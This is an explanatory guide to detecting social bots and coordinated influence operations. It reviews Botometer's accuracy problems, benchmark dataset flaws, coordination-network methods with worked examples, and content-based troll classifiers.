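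*Public Opinion Manipulation on Social Media* cites an AUC of 0.99 for this version. Giroux, Ariyarathne and colleagues (2024), in *Unmasking Social Bots*, report an F1 of 0.77 on a mixed dataset. AUC and F1 aren't directly comparable, but the precision and recall that Ariyarathne's team reported in 2026 for the same version give an F1 of 0.92. Results for one tool can vary that much depending on which accounts are tested.

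### Real people with high scores

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, tested version 3 of Botometer on accounts that should have been easy to classify. The humans included members of the US Congress and the German parliament, and the bots were mostly self-declared. They added a labelled set made by Botometer's developers, and collected scores for 4,134 accounts every day for three months in 2019.

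The AUC was 0.93 for distinguishing US politicians from bots but only 0.77 for distinguishing German politicians from the same bots. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser then resampled all their accounts so that 15% were bots, the upper end of the developers' estimate of the share on Twitter. At a cut-off of 0.76, precision was 59% and recall 20%. In the German comparison, precision was 24% and recall 10%, so about three in four flagged accounts belonged to elected politicians.

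Scores also changed from day to day. Over the three months, 27% of the mostly English-language declared bots scored above 0.76 on some days and below it on others, compared with only 0.6% of the US politicians.

Botometer's developers objected that some of the German politicians might have automated part of their posting. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser checked the 27 politicians whom the tool had wrongly flagged as bots. They found that one had automated some of her posts by linking her Facebook page to Twitter, while most of the others had been inactive. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser are more convincing on this point because they examined the accounts individually.

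In 2022, the computer scientist Florian Gallwitz and the data journalist Michael Kreil argued that Botometer studies of social bots had measured little except the tool's own mistakes. Their paper, *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, makes a logical argument and reports two manual checks.

The logical argument is against studies that count the accounts above a cut-off and report the total as the share of bots. Gallwitz and Kreil point out that setting a cut-off amounts to assuming how common bots are, which is what the study is meant to find out. Maggie, for example, is probably a bot under one assumption about other accounts and probably not under the other. Elon Musk's lawyers had the same problem in 2022, when he was trying to get out of buying Twitter and they used Botometer to claim that 33% of "visible accounts" were false or spam. Kai-Cheng Yang, one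 of the tool's developers, called the figure misleading, according to Giroux and colleagues.

Gallwitz and Kreil repeated Keller and Klinger's study of people who followed German parties on Twitter. The original study found that 9.9% of followers were bots during the 2017 campaign. Twenty months later, the same method and cut-off gave 51.8%. Gallwitz and Kreil checked 109 of the flagged accounts, picked at regular intervals down the list, and found no bots. More than a fifth had tweeted only once, and Botometer gives almost any account with a single tweet a score near the maximum.

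The other check covered a study of tweets about vaccines, whose researchers had shared their list of 197,971 supposed bots. The list could not have included inactive accounts. Of the 121 accounts Gallwitz and Kreil could examine, 116 were run by people and showed no sign of automation, among them a pediatrician in California and a technical manager at a health products company in Nigeria. The other five were harmless, such as a feed of Dutch research jobs. Even if all five count as bots, the precision in this sample was about 4%.

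Eleven more accounts in the sample had been deleted by the time of the check. Twitter may have removed some of them for being bots, but even if all eleven were bots, precision would have been only 12%. The check also covered only flagged accounts, so it can't show how many bots the tool missed or how many there were on Twitter.

Malicious social bots exist, even though tools can be bad at finding them. Gallwitz and Kreil, who define these bots as automated accounts that pose as people to manipulate opinion, went too far in concluding that they had "yet to see a single credible example." The Russian bot farm that the US Justice Department exposed in 2024 fits their definition well, since its software invented hundreds of people, many of them American.

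Yang and colleagues' 2023 chapter is a general guide rather than a reply to Gallwitz and Kreil, but it deals with several of the same problems. They say that accuracy falls on accounts unlike those in the training data, and that the best solution is for researchers to label accounts from the debate they are studying and train their own classifier. They also call it tempting but problematic to treat every account above an arbitrary cut-off as a bot. They suggest comparing the distribution of scores in two groups, or repeating the analysis with several cut-offs, as Bal and Pacheco did for Brazil.

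Rauchfleisch and Kaiser rejected comparing score ranges because, in their data, two sets of accounts with the same share of bots could have quite different ranges. Unless two groups are alike in language and activity, a difference in their scores may therefore reflect those factors rather than the share of bots.

The critics are right on the narrow point that researchers should not score everyone in a debate and publish the share above a cut-off, and the developers themselves give nearly the same advice. This problem affects Bessi and Ferrara's well-known estimate for the 2016 US election, which depended on such a count.

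### Simple questions that beat the benchmarks

All this leaves a puzzle. If bots are so hard to detect, why do classifiers keep scoring above 90% on the labelled datasets?

Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023), in *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*, trained decision trees on the datasets most researchers use, limiting each tree to between one and four tests in a row. On most of the datasets, the trees did nearly as well as the best published models, and the tests they used explain why.

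| Dataset | What the small tree asks | Its accuracy | Best published model |
|---|---|---|---|
| cresci-2017 | Has the account tweeted the word "earthquake"? | 98% | about 100% |
| twibot-2020 | Is the account verified? | 82% | about 87% |
| caverlee-2011 | Two questions, with the account's creation date important | 91% | about 99% |

In cresci-2017, the "genuine" accounts came from an earlier project on detecting natural disasters through Twitter, so they had all tweeted about earthquakes. Twibot-2020 started from well-known users, added the accounts around them and automatically labelled verified accounts as human. For caverlee-2011, researchers set traps for spammers over about eight months. Spam accounts don't last long, so few of those they caught were more than a month old when collection began.

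Varol and colleagues first trained Botometer on the caverlee-2011 honeypot accounts. Account age was one of Botometer's features, so part of the original AUC of 0.95 may reflect when and how the spammers were collected.

Hays and colleagues then tested models on each dataset after training them on all the others. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of bots and the share of humans identified correctly, so guessing gives 0.5. Seven of the ten datasets scored between 0.52 and 0.62. The other three scored 0.77 to 0.84, but they shared accounts or collection methods with the training data.

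When Hays and colleagues trained models on one dataset and tested them on another, they used only a few profile counts, such as followers and tweets. Botometer uses far more features, but the small number doesn't seem to explain the result, which was much the same when the models used every feature that each pair of datasets had in common.

Botometer's developers had run into the same problem. In one experiment, some classifiers did worse than guessing on a new dataset, meaning accounts that resembled bots in one dataset resembled humans in another. When they built BotometerLite, a faster version that uses only profile information, they trained classifiers on every combination of eight datasets, and the best one used five, so adding more labelled accounts can make a detector worse.

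### Accounts that are part person, part program

Cyborg accounts, which mix human and automated activity, are hard to label. An annotator has to mark each one as bot, human or undecided, and Varol and colleagues dropped the undecided accounts from their data. They wrote that it was unclear how to label cyborgs or how common they were. *A Decade of Social Bot Detection* concludes that a choice between bot and human can't describe such accounts.

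Botometer's score, which runs from 0 to 1, does not measure how much of an account's activity is automated. A score of 0.5 could come from an account that software runs half the time, from a person with unusually regular habits, or from an account unlike any in the training data. Giroux and colleagues designed a classifier that reports its uncertainty with each result and separates uncertainty due to ambiguous data from uncertainty due to the model's limits. That helps an analyst decide when to collect more data, but the classifier still sorts accounts only into bots and humans.

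Another approach is to score the same account repeatedly. In a 2024 study of 3.1 million Twitter users, Lynnette Ng and colleagues counted the accounts that switched between bot-like and human-like behaviour, known as cyborgs. Many belonged to genuine activists and public figures, who have good reasons to schedule some posts and write others themselves, so being a cyborg is weak evidence that an account is part of an influence operation. Some apparent switches may also be errors, since many openly declared bots in Rauchfleisch and Kaiser's data moved back and forth between bot and human scores.

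Ordinary users seem comfortable with a third category. *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?* (Elmas, 2026) reports that when Botometer's website asked visitors to label accounts they had looked up, 897 of the 5,710 responses chose "cyborg". About 27% of the reasons given for that label mentioned accounts working together, and 7% mentioned that somebody had taken the account over. A test that examines one account at one moment can't check for either.

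### Graphs and language models

Newer detectors differ mainly in their inputs. A graph neural network treats each account as a point and each follow, retweet or mention as a line between points. It describes each account by its own features and those of its neighbours, so it could flag an account with an ordinary profile if most of the accounts around it were known bots. Detectors based on language models turn an account's posts into lists of numbers that represent their wording and meaning. A classifier then learns from these lists instead of from hand-made features such as the share of adjectives.

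A neural network that reads tweets scored about 100% on cresci-2017, and a graph neural network scored 87% on twibot-2020. But much simpler tests came close on the same datasets. Asking one question about earthquakes scored 98% on cresci-2017, and checking whether an account was verified scored 82% on twibot-2020, five percentage points below the graph network.

A fair test would use accounts from a dataset that was not used in training. Hays and colleagues ran their cross-dataset tests with random forests. They thought it implausible that neural networks would do much better, since very simple rules already captured most of the useful information in the datasets. They did not test this, and a model that uses the connections between accounts has information that their forests lacked. Still, an analyst should treat a high score on a familiar benchmark only as a reason to try a detector on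 hand-checked accounts.

Language models may also have made bots harder to identify by their wording. The fox8 bots, for example, posted text written by ChatGPT. Elmas points to a 2026 proposal by G. Katyal to rely on an account's history, because it is harder to fake than the content of posts, and to study how an account's behaviour changes over its lifetime.

Graph detectors also need more data, and X now charges for it. Maggie follows 2,400 accounts. If X bills each as a profile, at its listed price of one cent, collecting them would cost $24 for a single suspect.

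### Whether Botometer still runs

Botometer can no longer check an account's current activity. Twitter tightened access to its data in 2023, and use of the tool fell from roughly 520 checks a day in June to none by early July. The university revived it in September 2024 as Botometer X, which supplies only past scores. These can help with a study of an event such as the 2022 midterm elections, but they don't show what an account has done, or whether it has changed hands, since live checking stopped.

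The old scores carry some information. Elmas studied 834,749 accounts that individual visitors had looked up between 2020 and 2023, and checked which later vanished from a 1% sample of public tweets. Within about three months, 13.5% of the lowest-scoring quarter had vanished, compared with 19.8% of the highest-scoring quarter. The gap is modest, and accounts go quiet for many reasons, but the comparison doesn't depend on anyone's labels.

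To test accounts that are active today, an analyst has to buy data and train a classifier. At X's listed prices, the data Botometer used for each account (a profile, 200 posts and 100 mentions) would cost about $1.51, or $1,510 for a thousand accounts. Profiles alone, which BotometerLite used, would cost about $10 for a thousand.

### When the test is worth running

Tests of single accounts work best on cheap amplification accounts such as fake followers. These have sold for as little as $12 per thousand, and at that price sellers don't write posts or hold conversations for them. *A Decade of Social Bot Detection* describes a study of about 3,000 fake followers bought from several vendors, which classifiers detected easily using 19 features that are easy to collect. Hays and colleagues found that a small decision tree could separate fake followers from people with 94% accuracy. Vendors' methods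 may have changed since researchers collected these accounts.

Bot scores can also flag accounts that retweet heavily. In Elmas's data, retweeting was most common at scores around 0.6. The typical account with a very low score sent about 41% of its posts as replies, compared with 2% at the top of the scale. The scores are therefore better at detecting accounts that repeat and broadcast than accounts that reply to people, so this kind of test may catch bulk reposting but miss an operation that relies on AI-written comments.

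An analyst who wants to know whether bots are boosting a politician's posts can score the accounts that retweeted them and compare the results with scores for accounts that retweeted a similar politician in the same language and weeks. The analyst should exclude accounts with only a few posts, try several cut-offs, and check a random sample of accounts by hand on both sides of the cut-off. Gallwitz and Kreil also argue that researchers should publish the account names behind any claim about bots so that others can check them. When accounts belong to private individuals, sharing the list with other researchers would do less harm than publishing it.

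Even a correct result shows only whether an account is automated, not whether it is part of a propaganda operation. A detector could correctly flag a hospital doctor's scheduled posts as automated, and it would have been right to classify the Internet Research Agency's hand-run accounts as human.

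## Testing groups of accounts for coordination

A person who runs an account carefully can pass every test for automation, but has a harder time hiding that forty colleagues are promoting the same links in the same weeks. Researchers therefore began comparing accounts with one another.

Early detectors, as Da San Martino and colleagues describe them, first classified each account separately as malicious or legitimate, then treated clusters of malicious accounts as coordinated. If the classifier mistook a troll for an ordinary user, the second step left that account out. Newer methods compare accounts with each other from the start. They assume that people who act independently behave in varied ways, so a large group of accounts with nearly identical behaviour is suspicious.

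Most of these methods need no labelled dataset, and they can find accounts that people run by hand. Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, looked for coordinated groups in five collections of Twitter data and had bot scores for three of them. In two of the three, most of the coordinated accounts had low, human-like scores.

The usual tool is a coordination network, a graph that links accounts whose actions are more alike than chance would explain. It can link two accounts that have never had any contact, for example because both retweeted the same posts. The 2010 system Truthy instead linked two accounts when one retweeted or mentioned the other.

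### From posts to clusters

Most studies build the network in roughly the same way:

1. Choose a trace, meaning a kind of action that unrelated people would seldom have in common. Typical choices are sharing the same links, reposting the same posts, using the same hashtags in the same order, posting nearly identical text, or posting at the same moments.
2. Drop accounts with too little activity. Two accounts that have each shared a single link, and the same one, would match perfectly, but that would mean very little. Many studies require about ten items.
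3. Build a table with a row for each account and a column for each item, and enter how often the account used the item.
4. Give rare items more weight than popular ones.
5. Compute the similarity of every pair of rows.
6. Keep the strongest links and delete the rest.
7. Read off the clusters, which are the groups of accounts that remain connected.

Suppose an analyst has collected the links that 1,000 accounts shared. Links 1 and 4 lead to big news stories, and 500 accounts shared each. Links 2 and 3 lead to an obscure website, and only four accounts shared each. To weight a link, the analyst divides 1,000 by the number of accounts that shared it and takes the natural logarithm of the result.

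| | Link 1 | Link 2 | Link 3 | Link 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts that shared it | 500 | 4 | 4 | 500 |
| Weight | 0.69 | 5.52 | 5.52 | 0.69 |
| Account A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Account B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Account C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The standard measure is cosine similarity. It multiplies the two rows together column by column, adds up the results, and divides the total by the product of the rows' lengths, where a row's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The result ranges from 0, when two accounts have nothing in common, to 1, when their rows have the same proportions.

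A and B have two links in common and each of their rows has a length of √3, so their similarity without weights is 2 / (√3 × √3), or 0.67. A and C have one link in common, which gives 1 / (√3 × √2), or 0.41. C looks fairly similar to A, although half of all the accounts shared that link.

With weights, the sum for A and B is 5.52² + 5.52², or about 61. Each of their rows has a length of 7.84, so their similarity is about 0.99. The sum for A and C is only 0.69², or 0.48. Dividing it by the product of their lengths, 7.84 and 0.98, gives a similarity of about 0.06. Any cut-off between 0.06 and 0.99 links A to B and leaves C out.

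Formulas for the weights differ slightly. *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior* (Silva, Pote and colleagues, 2026) adds 1 to the ratio before taking the logarithm, which would give 0.98 and 0.10 here.

A similarity of 0.99 doesn't mean there is a 99% chance that A and B work together. They might both read the same small blog, and two rare links are weak evidence either way, which is why the minimum in step 2 matters.

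### What the first studies found

Pacheco and colleagues applied this approach to five kinds of trace.

| Trace | Subject of the data | What linked two accounts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account names | Accounts that people had looked up on Botometer | Both had used the same name at some point | 7,879 accounts |
| Images | Hong Kong protests | Overlap in images, strongest 1% | 315 accounts in three groups, one for the protests and two against |
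| Hashtags | 2018 US midterm elections | Same sequence of five or more hashtags on one day | 1,809 accounts |
| Retweets | White Helmets, a Syrian volunteer organisation | Similarity of retweets, strongest 0.5% | One group for the organisation, one against |
| Timing | Cryptocurrencies | Similarity of posting times in 30-minute periods, strongest 0.5% | Groups promoting coins, and a lot of other spam |

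Shared account names are good evidence of coordination because there are few innocent reasons for several accounts to take turns using one name. In one group, six accounts passed around seven names, including @ProTrumpMvmt and @AntiTrumpMvmt, and appeared to be running fundraising campaigns aimed at both sides. To compare images, the researchers reduced each one to its mix of colours, so slightly altered copies still matched.

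The researchers had no list of the operations in their data and did not compare their results with those of another method. For three of the traces, they checked by hand how many accounts in the suspicious clusters were coordinated. Precision was high for retweets but low for timing, partly because many of the accounts that posted at the same times were advertising something other than cryptocurrencies. The checks could not measure recall, because nobody knew how many coordinated accounts the method had missed.

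*Unmasking the Web of Deceit* filled that gap with Twitter's archive of suspended accounts. It tested five traces on 49 million tweets from operations in six countries and about 13 million from control accounts that had discussed the same subjects. The scores below are average AUCs, for which guessing gives 0.50. The first column uses the cut-offs from earlier studies, and the second uses those that worked best on this data.

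| Trace | Earlier cut-offs | Best cut-offs |
|---|---|---|
| Shared links | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| Shared retweets | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| Hashtag sequences | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Retweeting the same accounts within seconds | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| Near-identical text | 0.47 | 0.52 |

The earlier cut-offs did little better than guessing. Most were very strict because their designers had no labels and wanted to avoid accusing genuine users. The results in the second column are better than an investigator could expect on a new operation, because the researchers needed the labels to find the best cut-offs.

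The researchers kept accounts with high eigenvector centrality, a score that rises when an account is linked to many well-connected accounts, instead of keeping only the strongest links. Keeping the strongest links finds accounts that closely resemble at least one other account, while centrality also counts weak similarities if there are enough of them. The change raised precision by 0.42 on average, with about the same recall.

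No single trace worked for every country. The network of shared links included 94% of the Russian operation accounts but only 44% of the Cuban ones, while the network of shared retweets included 94% of the Cuban accounts and 59% of the Russian ones. A network that merged all five included at least 84% of the operation accounts in each country, and reached an average AUC of 0.83 and an F1 of 0.76. A classifier trained on accounts' positions in the merged network raised the F1 to 0.82, with a precision of 0.96, but it needs labelled accounts for training.

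Part of this success may come from the controls' shorter records. The Chinese operation accounts had about 2,660 tweets each and their controls about 46, so the operation accounts had many more chances to share something with other accounts. The paper warns that the controls might form separate networks for reasons other than being genuine.

*On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis* (2020) trained classifiers to distinguish the coordination networks of influence operations from those of ordinary Twitter communities. The classifiers were reliable on familiar material but performed worse on campaigns and legitimate communities that were not in their training data.

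### Across platforms and on video

Links help researchers follow an operation from one platform to another, because a web address is the same everywhere. In *Exposing Cross-Platform Coordinated Inauthentic Activity*, Cinus, Minici and Luceri (2024) compared links in posts about the US election on X, Facebook and Telegram in May and June 2024. In the resulting network, accounts on X were connected to Telegram channels, while Facebook accounts were mostly separate. The coordinated channels made up about 1% of the Telegram channels they observed but posted nearly half of all the links to Russian state-affiliated media. None of these coordinated channels was connected to a media organisation.

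They also searched each platform for accounts that posted nearly identical text. Few accounts turned up in both searches (1.3% on Telegram, 0.5% on X and none on Facebook). A search for similar text alone would have found 57 of the 233 coordinated channels on Telegram and 221 of the 764 coordinated accounts on X.

Nobody has confirmed who ran these accounts, and the same is true of those identified in *Uncovering Coordinated Cross-Platform Information Operations* (2024). The paper started with a network of about 2,000 X accounts that had discussed the election, and strict filtering left 34. These accounts promoted conservative content and the Republican candidate on X, YouTube and other websites. By late October 2024, X had suspended only eight of them. The platform may have missed the other 26 or decided that they broke no rules, so suspensions can't show whether the method identified the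 right accounts.

TikTok poses a different problem because most content is video and users seldom repost. Luceri, Salkar and colleagues (2025), in *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok*, analysed 793,000 videos from August and September 2024 about the US election. Hashtag sequences gave the clearest result. In August, 68 accounts used identical sequences, so each was linked to all the others.

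All 68 accounts had usernames that began with the same presidential candidate's name. Their videos carried the same watermark, they posted within five minutes of one another, and over a third of the videos had AI-generated voiceovers. Usernames and watermarks were not used to build the network, so they are independent evidence that the accounts belonged together.

Comparing links revealed a second group, which grew from 16 accounts in August to 33 in September. Its accounts used the other candidate's name and promoted a page that offered a free film in exchange for visitors' names and email addresses. Comparing posting times also revealed this group, along with accounts that did not include the link, people selling both Republican and Democratic merchandise, and accounts that copied a popular stock market channel. Accounts that post at similar times may only be trying to make money.

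Several other traces didn't help detect coordination on TikTok. Comparing video transcripts revealed nothing suspicious, and neither did looking for users who had responded to the same people through Duet and Stitch, TikTok's tools for combining one's own video with somebody else's. Users often respond this way to argue about politics.

*Detecting Coordinated Behaviour on Video-First Platforms* (2025) reached a similar conclusion from TikTok videos about the European Parliament elections in Germany. It compared accounts on several kinds of similarity at once, and the largest networks were based on similarities that TikTok encourages. The paper concluded that a significant share of what it detected was probably ordinary behaviour.

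### Choosing the cut-offs

Researchers often keep a fixed share of the links between accounts, such as the strongest 0.5%. This is convenient, but it flags accounts as suspect even in a debate with no operation, because every set of links has a strongest 0.5%.

Cinus and colleagues tried to derive the cut-offs from the data. They used density, the share of possible links within a group that exist. The TikTok group of 68 accounts had a density of 1 in August, because all 2,278 possible links were present. They raised the cut-offs for similarity and centrality step by step and measured the density of the loosest group that remained. They then chose the point at which this density began to change sharply, assuming that most bystanders had dropped out by then.

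The clusters often reveal a bad cut-off. If it is too low, suspicious accounts merge into one very large group with newspapers, celebrities' fans and people who follow the news. If it is too high, only a few isolated pairs are left. An analyst can run the test at several cut-offs and check whether the same groups keep appearing. Reading posts by accounts just below the cut-off also helps, since those accounts may be no different from the ones just above it.

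A test's minimum activity level also affects how many accounts it can assess. Silva and colleagues required at least ten suitable posts and ten different items that other accounts had also used. In the nine operations they studied, only about half of the roughly 9,800 operation accounts met both requirements. In one Iranian operation, 227 out of 2,519 did. Published scores usually cover only the accounts that a test could assess, so an analyst should ask how many it left out.

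#### Time windows

Two accounts that repost the same video within seconds of each other are more suspicious than two that do so within a week. *Setting the clock* (Panayiotou, Mannocci and Tesconi, 2026) examines how the result depends on the window, the period in which two actions count as simultaneous. It builds networks of shared reposts for 14 labelled campaigns, with windows from ten seconds to one day.

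Short time windows produced groups made up almost entirely of operation accounts, while longer ones included more ordinary users who had reposted the same things. But short windows missed slow campaigns. Groups dominated by operation accounts appeared in more than 80% of the short windows in the Egypt and UAE campaign and the Ghana and Nigeria campaign, but hardly ever in the Armenian campaign and one of the Venezuelan ones.

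The precision figures are higher than an analyst could expect in practice. They cover only windows in which operation accounts formed the majority of at least one group, and an analyst without labels can't tell which windows those are.

Panayiotou and colleagues also tried overlapping windows, so that two posts on either side of a window boundary would still count as simultaneous. This made little difference, possibly because they already merged each window with the next before looking for groups, which solves much of the boundary problem.

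It makes sense to run the test with several time windows, such as a minute, an hour and a day. If a group appears only in the one-day network, its members may share only an interest in the same news.

#### Comparison with chance

Very active accounts have many items in common simply because they post so much, and weighting rare items does not fully correct for this. Silva and colleagues therefore estimate how similar two accounts would be by chance. They keep the number of items each account shared and the popularity of each item, but shuffle which account shared what. They draw 100,000 shuffled similarities for pairs as active as the real one and count how many are at least as high as the real similarity. This gives a p-value:

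p = (1 + number of shuffled similarities at least as high) / 100,001

A small p-value means that chance would seldom produce a match as close as the one observed. In data on a Cuban operation, two pairs of accounts both had a hashtag similarity of about 0.74. The p-value was below 0.01 for the less active pair but above 0.9 for the more active pair, which means chance would usually produce a match at least that close between accounts as active as the second pair. A similarity cut-off of 0.7 would have flagged both pairs. The typical similarity by chance rose with hashtag use, from about 0.2 for pairs that had each used hashtags ten times to above 0.9 for pairs that had used them 500 times.

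A p-value below 0.01 is weak evidence that any one pair is coordinated. A thousand accounts make 499,500 pairs, so about 5,000 could fall below 0.01 by chance. Without correcting for this, Silva and colleagues multiply each pair's p-values for retweets, hashtags and links, then multiply the results across all of an account's partners. The final number is no longer a probability, but it can be used to rank accounts. An account that is slightly too similar to many others can rank above one with a single unlikely match.

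Across the nine operations, this version had an average AUC of about 0.75. It separated the accounts of one Venezuelan operation from genuine accounts almost perfectly and scored 0.97 for the Cuban operation. For one Iranian operation it scored 0.34, so it usually ranked genuine accounts as more suspicious than the operation's. The researchers compared eight versions of their method but no other methods, so it is not yet clear how much the comparison with chance improves detection.

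### The Ukraine and Bulgaria network

A network in Meta's August 2026 report illustrates why analysts need more than one trace. Meta linked it to a Ukrainian living in Bulgaria and removed 72 Facebook accounts and 16 Instagram accounts. The network had also been active on TikTok, X and Telegram. It ran Pages and websites that looked like local news outlets in ten countries, including the United States, Germany, Italy and Moldova. The operators used them to promote support for Ukraine's military, warn of Russian influence in the European Union and try to weaken politicians they considered pro-Russian.

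A language model wrote the websites' articles, and each was different, so searching for copies would have found little. The articles appeared under the names of invented journalists, with fake accounts on Meta's platforms to make the journalists seem real.

Two clusters of accounts spread the material. One posted links directly to the Pages it was targeting. The other posted identical text in very quick succession, which Meta took as a sign that a script was running the accounts.

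Meta doesn't say how it found each cluster, but the method above suggests how an outside analyst could have found them. A table of accounts and links might have exposed the first cluster, especially if the analyst had grouped the links by website. Comparing posts made within a minute or so of one another would have suited the second. Neither method would necessarily have connected the two clusters, because an account that posts only text has an empty row in the table of links. To connect them, the analyst would have had to notice that both were promoting the same Pages.

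The network was also easy to overlook. If spread evenly over ten countries, its 72 Facebook accounts would come to about seven per country, few enough that an analyst studying one country might have dismissed them. Only about 500 accounts followed its Instagram accounts, so a search that began with popular posts would probably have missed it.

### Fans, activists and newsrooms

People also coordinate without deceiving anyone. On 22 October 2018, the largest group that Pacheco and colleagues found through hashtags consisted of 404 accounts using an app called Backfire Trump, which tweeted at President Trump whenever somebody died from gun violence. Over a longer period the group had 1,175 accounts. The test correctly identified these accounts as acting together, but it could not show whether their owners had chosen to take part in a protest.

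Cinus and colleagues had a clearer false alarm. All 16 Facebook accounts they flagged for posting similar text belonged to The Young Turks, a left-leaning American media network. A media company has good reason to publish the same story on several of its Pages.

Duplicate text can also come from the share buttons on news websites, which fill in the same message for everyone who clicks. On TikTok, Luceri and colleagues repeatedly found a cluster of users who replied to the same people. These users were committed partisans defending their side, and most were open about it in their profiles.

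Giving rare items more weight doesn't solve this and can make it worse. Suppose 15 residents of a village are campaigning against a quarry, and they all share links to the campaign's website, which almost nobody else shares. Those links get very high weights, so the residents look almost identical to one another, as A and B did in the worked example.

Comparing the accounts with chance doesn't help much either, because the shuffled data represents people who pick items at random in proportion to their popularity, while the residents pick items about the quarry. Silva and colleagues acknowledge that their method ignores shared interests, so some of what it finds may not be coordination. It is better to compare the accounts with other people who care about the same subject. Deciding whether a coordinated group is deceptive requires separate evidence about who is behind the accounts.

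### When AI rewrites the posts

Duplicate text was a poor sign of coordination even when operators copied and pasted, with an AUC of 0.47. Language models make it less reliable still because they can word the same message differently for every account.

Researchers compare texts with software that turns each post into a list of numbers representing its meaning, so it may match two versions of one message even if their wording differs. The more freely it matches paraphrases, the more often it also matches posts by strangers who have the same opinion about the same event. Raising the similarity required for a match reduces these false matches but misses more of the rewritten posts.

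Other traces depend less on wording:

- Links still have to lead somewhere. The TikTok accounts promoting the film used slightly different web addresses, but all of them led to the same page, so analysts should compare where links end up.
- Hashtags may survive because operators need them to reach a particular audience. Pacheco and colleagues predicted this in 2020, before ChatGPT, and the Backfire Trump app supports them, since its tweets varied in wording but used the same hashtags. The order is less dependable. One group on TikTok used much the same hashtags in a different order, and posting times exposed accounts that the sequences had missed.
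- Reposts contain no new text to rewrite.
- Posting times don't depend on the text either, although a long window will also catch ordinary users.
- Changes to accounts can coincide. A Russian network aimed at Hungary had created some of its Pages months in advance, and according to Meta it renamed its dormant Pages simultaneously just before its campaign began.
- The accounts that a group promotes can give it away, as with the main accounts of the Israeli "Mother-Child" network.

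There is some evidence that these traces still work. The networks in Meta's August report all used AI, and Meta says it found them through behaviour, technical data and analysis of connections between accounts. This doesn't show how many networks it missed. *Beyond Content* (Schneider, Yuan and Rizoiu, 2026) identified Internet Research Agency accounts on Reddit somewhat more accurately from the sequence of their actions than from their text, though people wrote most of that text before language models were available.

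The AUCs above come from operations that predate ChatGPT, so they may not hold for operations that use AI to write their posts. The traces also depend on accounts having something in common. An account that writes its own posts, includes no links and reposts nothing has an almost empty row in most of these tables, whoever runs it.

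## Testing what accounts write and how they behave over time

Even if an account has almost nothing for a coordination test to compare, its operator still has to produce text and decide each day whether to post, reply or stay quiet. An analyst can test the content of the posts, check whether an AI wrote them, or study the order of the account's actions. These tests suit accounts that people run by hand and accounts that post text from a language model, even if nothing about them looks automated.

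### Posts that don't fit

Alizadeh, Shapiro and colleagues (2020), in *Content-Based Features Predict Social Media Influence Operations*, tested whether posts alone are enough to identify an influence campaign. They used 7.2 million posts by about 8,000 accounts from Chinese, Russian and Venezuelan campaigns aimed at the United States between late 2015 and 2019. The posts came from Twitter and, for the Russian campaign, also from Reddit. The researchers compared them with posts by random American users and by politically engaged ones.

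The researchers worked with posts that contained a link. Some of their features describe the post itself, such as its timing, its word count and whether the link leads to a news site. Others, which they call metacontent, describe how the post relates to what else people were sharing at the time, such as whether its link leads to one of the 25 political sites that trolls shared most. Metacontent helps identify troll posts that look normal on their own. For example, both trolls and ordinary users linked to local news, but the trolls tended to mention different users in those posts, according to the Princeton School of Public and International Affairs' *Tracking Misinformation Campaigns in Real-Time Is Possible, Study Shows* (2020).

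Because subjects change quickly, the team trained new classifiers for every month of each campaign. They set five tasks of increasing practical interest:

- Distinguish a campaign's posts from ordinary posts in the same month.
- Train on one month and find the campaign's posts in the next.
- Find posts by accounts that the classifier has never seen.
- Train on accounts from one of the platform's data releases and find those in another.
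- Train on one platform and find the campaign on a different one.

The team ran 463 tests, and in almost all of them the classifiers could separate the campaign's posts from ordinary ones. Schneider and colleagues report macro-F1 scores of 0.74 to 0.99, depending on the campaign and platform. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 for operation accounts and the F1 for ordinary ones. Meysam Alizadeh, the lead researcher, put performance at close to 99% for the Venezuelan campaign, about 90% for the Chinese and about 85% for the Russian.

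The Venezuelan accounts were easy to find because they retweeted only certain people and topics. The Russian accounts were better at looking like ordinary Americans, and the clues that exposed them kept changing. In early 2016 they often linked to far-right sites, which didn't fit the rest of what they posted. A year later they stood out because they linked to political websites in an odd way. They also became harder to find over time. The researchers think public exposure may have forced the trolls to change tactics, though they also seem to have posted less in 2018.

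The classifiers did worse the further ahead they had to predict, and the researchers found no stable set of features that would identify influence campaigns in general. The method can therefore help an analyst with a fresh list of exposed accounts find others from the same campaign, but it is much less useful for discovering a campaign nobody has noticed.

### Named propaganda techniques

A classifier can flag a post as suspicious without giving an analyst any reason. *X-Troll* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that also looks for rhetorical techniques and shows which words led to its decision. It covers three techniques in particular: loaded language, which uses emotionally charged words to provoke a reaction; appeals to commonality, which present a partisan position as what everybody believes; and doubt, which persistently questions credible sources without offering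 another explanation.

The detector starts from a general language model and adds four small modules. One learns how writers express judgments and build a persona, one whether a post contains propaganda, one which technique it uses, and one how trolls in general write. The researchers trained the modules with a method called low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original model unchanged and adds a correction to its weights:

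W′ = W + BA

W is a large table of numbers inside the model. Training fills in two narrow tables, B and A, which together form a correction to W. If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it holds a million numbers. With B and A only eight numbers wide, the correction needs 16,000, so a team can train it on little data. The detector then weighs the four modules against one another and classifies the account from its whole timeline.

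Tian and colleagues tested X-Troll, a detector that uses knowledge of propaganda techniques, on accounts that Twitter had linked to three campaigns: 70 accounts that attacked NATO, 31 from Russia's Internet Research Agency, and 257 that posted about Xinjiang in China's interest. They compared these with accounts that had discussed the same subjects and with 2,000 random users. Without any labelled examples, X-Troll's best version reached an F1 of 0.648, against 0.523 for GPT-4. With five examples it reached 0.717, against 0.689 for MetaTroll, an earlier specialised detector, so knowledge of propaganda techniques brought a small gain. After full training, X-Troll reached 0.885.

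The module for specific techniques counted most for the anti-NATO accounts, while the module for judgments and personas counted most for the Internet Research Agency's accounts. A classifier that looked only for obvious propaganda would therefore have performed badly on the Agency's accounts.

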